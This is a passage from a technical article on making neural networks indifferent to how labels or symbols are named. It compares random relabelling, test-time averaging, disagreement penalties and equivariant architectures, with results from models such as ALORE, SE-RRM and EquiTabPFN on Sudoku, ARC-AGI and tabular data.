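|---|---|---|
| Random renaming during training | None for a single network | Training must cover many versions of each problem |
| Averaging over relabellings at test time | Exact equivariance, if the average includes every relabelling | One run of the model per relabelling |
| Penalty on disagreement | None, unless the penalty reaches zero on every input | A second run of the model in each training step |
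| Equivariant layers | Exact equivariance for any weights | More computation in each run, and a symmetry that training cannot undo |

### Random renaming during training

In random renaming, the training program draws a new random permutation of the labels each time an example comes up and applies it to both the input and the correct answer. The shuffled class numbers in few-shot learning and TAIL's random label vectors are examples.

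For squared error, one can calculate exactly what this procedure rewards. Let z_σ = σ⁻¹f(σx) be the model's prediction for a renamed input, with the renaming undone, and let f̄(x) be the average of z_σ over all renamings. If y is the correct answer, then

average of ‖z_σ − y‖² = ‖f̄(x) − y‖² + average of ‖z_σ − f̄(x)‖².

The first term on the right is the error of the averaged prediction, and the second is the variance of the predictions across renamings. In the earlier example, where the model gave the correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the two terms are 0.16 and 0.06. Random renaming therefore penalises dependence on names directly, even if the original training data are lopsided.

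The penalty is weak when the variance is small, so a network can finish training with some dependence on the labelling. TabPFN's predictions, for example, still change with the class order after training on data that should be symmetric across classes. Training also covers only a sample of the possible renamings. The nine digits of a Sudoku have 9! = 362,880 permutations, so 1,000 renamed copies of a puzzle cover less than 0.3% of them, and the network has to generalise to the rest.

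### Averaging predictions at test time

Averaging needs no retraining. The user runs the model on renamed copies of a problem, converts each prediction back to the original labels, and averages the results. The average is exactly equivariant if it covers every relabelling, which takes 5! = 120 runs for five labels and 9! = 362,880 for nine. At a hundredth of a second per run, five labels take 1.2 seconds and nine take about an hour.

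In practice, users average over a random sample of renamings, which reduces the dependence on names without removing it. The TabPFN paper proposed this method for class order. Arbel and colleagues measured how often the averaged predictions still changed with the order, and found that stable predictions required many permutations, especially with more classes. With nine labels, users can instead average over only the nine cyclic shifts. This takes nine runs and makes the result exactly equivariant to shifts, but not to swapping two labels.

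Averaging cannot give a model a relational rule it never learned. If a model relies only on an identity shortcut, averaging over all renamings reduces it to guessing. This makes full averaging a useful test, because any accuracy that remains cannot depend on particular names. Averaging is also hard to apply to long outputs such as proofs, because one can average the probabilities of a few labels but not the text of two different proofs.

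### Penalising disagreement between two relabellings

A third method adds the squared difference between a model's predictions under two random relabellings to the training loss, much like Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' penalty for node identifiers. *Alignment-Guided Largest Table Overlap Size Estimation* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty to train ALORE, a model that estimates how much content two tables share when their rows and columns may be in different orders. Only exact matches between cells count, so the values act as interchangeable labels. ALORE assigns each value to one of two million numbered buckets, each with its own learned vector, and randomly permutes the bucket numbers during training. Equal values still share a vector, but which vector they share changes during training.

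Lee and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is twice the variance of the predictions across relabellings. Let X and Y be the model's predictions for one input under two relabellings, drawn independently and uniformly. X and Y have the same distribution, so

E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[X]E[Y] = 2(E[X²] − E[X]²) = 2Var(X).

For predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the variance is 0.06 and the expected penalty is twice that, 0.12. If the output itself contains labels, the program must undo the renamings before it compares the predictions. The expected penalty is then twice the sum of the variances of the output's components.

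If the main loss is squared error and the penalty has weight λ, this identity and the formula for random renaming together imply that the expected loss is the error of the averaged prediction plus (1 + 2λ) times the variance. The variance is therefore multiplied by one under random renaming alone and by three when a penalty with λ = 1 is added. ALORE's main loss is the absolute error, so the formula does not apply exactly, but the penalty has the same purpose.

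Lee and colleagues trained versions of ALORE on tables from Wikipedia and tested them on three collections. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated overlap, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Wikipedia | GitHub | Property sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bucket numbers | 0.036 | 0.179 | 0.256 |
| Random renaming | 0.052 | 0.169 | 0.223 |
| Random renaming with penalty | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.183 |

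Fixed numbers gave the lowest error on new tables from Wikipedia and the highest error on the other two collections, as one would expect from an identity shortcut. A model with fixed numbers can learn which values are common in Wikipedia tables, but this helps only on similar tables. All three versions had the same architecture and training tables, so the comparison tests the cause fairly directly.

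Random renaming alone made the model noticeably worse on Wikipedia, and adding the penalty reversed most of the decline. On the GitHub tables, the differences between versions are about as large as the variation among the five random seeds, so the property sales provide stronger evidence. Dependence on bucket numbers explains only part of the rise in error between Wikipedia and the property sales, which was 0.220 with fixed numbers and still 0.143 with both remedies.

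### Recurrent models with one sheet per symbol

The fourth method builds the symmetry into the network, as in Işık and Li's symbol-invariant transformer. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to puzzles. It starts from two 2025 models, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Both are small networks that improve an answer by applying the same block of layers repeatedly and that give each symbol its own learned vector.

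The symbol-equivariant model, SE-RRM, represents a Sudoku as a stack of sheets with one sheet for each digit. It processes the stack as follows:

1. The sheet for the digit 4 has a learned vector in every cell that contains a 4 and zeros everywhere else. All digits use the same vector. Empty cells have a sheet and a vector of their own.
2. Attention within each sheet compares different cells of the grid.
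3. Attention between sheets compares the digits at each cell.
4. A small feed-forward network processes every cell of every sheet with the same weights, and the model repeats these steps.
5. The output is one score for each digit at each cell, and the digit with the highest score is the answer.

The sheets work like the streams in Işık and Li's model, so swapping two digits in a puzzle only swaps their scores, and the model can handle a larger grid by adding sheets. However, with K symbols, attention between cells takes about K times as much computation, and Freinschlag and colleagues warn that the method may be impractical when there are many more symbols than positions.

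SE-RRM was trained on 1,000 standard 9×9 Sudokus with 1,000 altered copies of each, as many as HRM and TRM use. All three models were then tested on grids of other sizes without further training. In the table, the scores for the two larger grids are the share of empty cells filled correctly.

| Model | Weights | 9×9 puzzles solved | 4×4 puzzles solved | 16×16 cells correct | 25×25 cells correct |
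|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 63.5% | 0% | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| TRM | 7 million | 71.9% | 0% | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| SE-RRM | 2 million | 93.7% | 95.5% | 52.0% | 31.5% |

These scores come from 16 rounds of refinement. With 128 rounds, SE-RRM solved 98.8% of the 9×9 puzzles and TRM solved 79.8%, so the extra rounds did not bring TRM up to SE-RRM's level.

HRM and TRM cannot run on the larger grids because they have no vectors for the new digits. SE-RRM can run on them, but it fully solved none of the 216 puzzles of size 16×16 or the 42 of size 25×25. Its share of correct cells is far above the 6% and 4% expected from random guessing. However, a program that only ruled out digits already in the same row, column or box would also do better than chance, so these scores are weak evidence that the model learned to solve larger puzzles.

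The 4×4 result is more impressive, but dependence on digits may not be the only reason that HRM and TRM failed. They encode positions along a single line, while SE-RRM encodes rows and columns separately. If the program lists the cells row by row without padding, the cell below each cell comes nine places later in a 9×9 grid but four places later in a 4×4 grid. A model that had learned to use the cell nine places later would then use the wrong cell in a 4×4 grid, whatever it had learned about the digits.

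### How much of the gain comes from symmetry

Freinschlag and colleagues also tested a version of SE-RRM with a separate vector for each digit. It solved 89.7% of the 9×9 puzzles, compared with 93.7% for the version in which all digits share a vector. Sharing a vector therefore accounts for only 4 of the 22 percentage points between TRM and SE-RRM. The other 18 come from the rest of the design, including the same weights on every sheet. These shared weights probably make it easy for the network to learn to treat digits alike even when their vectors differ.

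Training settings had an even larger effect. When Freinschlag and colleagues trained both architectures with TRM's settings (a one-dimensional encoding of positions and a random rule for ending training on an example), TRM solved 79.4% of the puzzles and SE-RRM solved 68.4%. With SE-RRM's settings, SE-RRM solved 93.7% and TRM solved none. Each architecture did better with the settings chosen for it, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the symmetry. The best scores in these tests were 79.4% for TRM and 95.4% for SE-RRM.

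The same problem arises on ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which a few examples show how to transform a coloured grid. With two attempts per puzzle, the models solved:

| Model | Altered copies per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 1,000 | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 1,000 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| SE-RRM | 8 | 45.3% | 7.1% |

On the 120 test puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the scores of SE-RRM and TRM differ by less than one puzzle. But SE-RRM needed only eight copies of each puzzle, made by rotating and reflecting the grid, while HRM and TRM also relied on copies with permuted colours. Built-in symmetry replaced most of the augmentation here but did not make the model more accurate.

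Freinschlag and colleagues also changed TRM into SE-RRM step by step. TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 44.6% to 32.3% when they matched its settings to those of SE-RRM, then rose to 45.3% when they added the equivariant architecture. This 13-point gain should not all be credited to symmetry, because adding the architecture also added a second kind of attention and more computation. The matched TRM is also smaller than the original and seems poorly suited to the new settings, since the random stopping rule alone lowered its score to 34.8%.

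### EquiTabPFN and averaged class orders

Arbel and colleagues designed EquiTabPFN to fix TabPFN's dependence on class order. It gives each row one vector for its features and one for every class, whereas TabPFN combines a row's features and class into a single vector. For a labelled row, EquiTabPFN makes the class vectors by multiplying the same learned vector by 1 for the row's own class and by 0 for the others. In a row the model has to classify, every class starts with the same learned placeholder.

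Two kinds of attention then alternate. The first works within a row, where the class vectors attend only to the features, and the features attend to everything in the row. The second works between rows, and every row attends to the labelled rows. It processes the features and each class separately, with the same weights for all classes.

The decoder measures how similar the new row is to each labelled row, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the labels. If rows labelled "red" have a total weight of 0.7 and rows labelled "blue" have 0.3, the two classes start with those scores. A small network then adjusts each score separately, using the same parameters for every class, so swapping the two classes swaps their scores. The decoder is a softer version of the relational rule in the cat-and-dog problem, because it copies labels from similar examples.

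The ROC-AUC scores on 30 real datasets allow a comparison with averaged versions of the models, which combine predictions over several permutations of the classes and several subsamples of the data.

| Model | Single prediction | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 89.07 | 89.32 |
| EquiTabPFN | 89.30 | 89.49 |

A single prediction from EquiTabPFN is about as accurate as an average of several from TabPFN. Averaging improved EquiTabPFN by 0.18 points and TabPFN by 0.25. Permuting the classes cannot affect EquiTabPFN's predictions, so its gain must come from the subsamples. If the subsamples help both models equally, averaging over class orders accounts for only about 0.07 points of TabPFN's gain.

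These differences are very small. Arbel and colleagues also used the published TabPFN weights in this test, so the models differ in training run as well as architecture. Still, the results show that removing the dependence on class order need not reduce accuracy.

The new architecture has a clearer advantage when a table has many classes. TabPFN has a fixed number of inputs and outputs for classes, a limit that Arbel and colleagues trace to its lack of equivariance. EquiTabPFN can add class vectors as needed. Its training data had at most ten classes. On nine datasets with more than ten, its average ROC-AUC was 95.1, compared with 94.2 for a random forest and 93.9 for XGBoost, two standard methods for tables.

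### When the symmetry is wrong

Building in a symmetry that a problem lacks can do much more damage than leaving out one that it has. Freinschlag and colleagues measured this on mazes, where different symbols mark walls, the start and the end, so exchanging them changes the problem. SE-RRM solved 88.8% of 1,000 test mazes with a separate vector for each symbol, and none with a shared vector.

On Sudoku, where the symmetry is correct, using separate vectors lowered the score by only 4 points. Wrongly sharing vectors does much more harm because the network can then never learn to tell the symbols' meanings apart. With separate vectors, it can still learn to treat the symbols alike.

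Many symmetries hold for only part of the data. Wang and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting error for a classifier that must give every version of an input the same answer. In one of their examples, two versions of an input have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 and different correct answers. Two other inputs make up the remaining 0.3 and share one correct answer. The classifier does best by answering correctly for the version with probability 0.4, so its error is at least 0.3.

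The same bound applies to handwritten digits. Suppose that all ten digits are equally common and that an upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9. A classifier that must ignore half-turns gives both digits the same answer, so it misclassifies at least 10% of the pictures. For numerical answers, the minimum squared error is the variance of the correct answers among the versions of an input, averaged over the data. Berman and colleagues found that a mismatch between a model's symmetry and the data can also make the model's confidence less reliable, because the model may treat errors caused by its own symmetry as noise in the data.

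When data are scarce, a slightly wrong symmetry can still be worth imposing. In Elesedy and Zaidi's linear model, suppose the correct answer depends slightly on the order of ten input coordinates, and let b be the average squared size of this dependence. Forcing the fitted model to ignore the order adds an error of b but removes the error from estimating the dependence. With noise of variance σ², the symmetry helps if b is below 0.23σ² with 50 training examples, or below 0.018σ² with 500. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls an incorrect symmetry "necessarily detrimental to learning", which is too strong for small training sets.

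By contrast, that paper suggests that extrinsic symmetries, such as swapping the tags when every cat has tag 1, may help a network learn. Wang and colleagues later showed that they can also do harm. In the cat-and-dog problem, when blurred pictures make the relational rule unreliable, removing the shortcut is worthwhile only if the tags might change.

Enforcing even a correct symmetry discards information when names carry useful hints, as variable names in a program do. Both random renaming during training and a symmetric architecture keep the model from using these hints.

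One compromise is to start from a symmetric network and let training break the symmetry where necessary. For ARC-AGI, SE-RRM adds a vector for each combination of puzzle and colour. Within a puzzle, these vectors start out equal, so the model treats all colours alike at first. If a puzzle's rule is to turn red squares blue, training can make the vectors for red and blue different. The trained model is then no longer guaranteed to be exactly symmetric, so a tester would need to check how it responds when colours are renamed.

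### Choosing between equivalent answers

Even a correct symmetry can prevent a model from giving an answer. Suppose that a relabelling σ leaves an input unchanged, so σx = x. An equivariant function must then satisfy

f(x) = f(σx) = σf(x),

which means that the relabelling must leave the output unchanged too. A model cannot prefer one of two labels that play exactly the same role in the problem.

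For example, suppose 8 and 9 are both missing from the clues of a Sudoku, and the puzzle has exactly two solutions, which differ only by swapping 8 and 9. Either solution is acceptable, but an equivariant model has to give 8 and 9 the same score in each of the 18 cells where they belong. If the program breaks ties in favour of the smaller digit, it writes 8 in all 18 cells. If it tosses a coin for each cell, the chance of a correct solution is 2/2¹⁸, or 1 in 131,072.

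The usual Sudoku test avoids this problem because its puzzles have only one solution. For other tasks, the program can make one choice at random and run the model again. Once one cell contains an 8, the two digits no longer play the same role, and the model can work out the other 17 cells. Random vectors for the labels, as in Işık and colleagues' method, break the tie in a similar way. A given run may produce either solution, but both are equally likely, so the procedure still treats the two labels alike on average.
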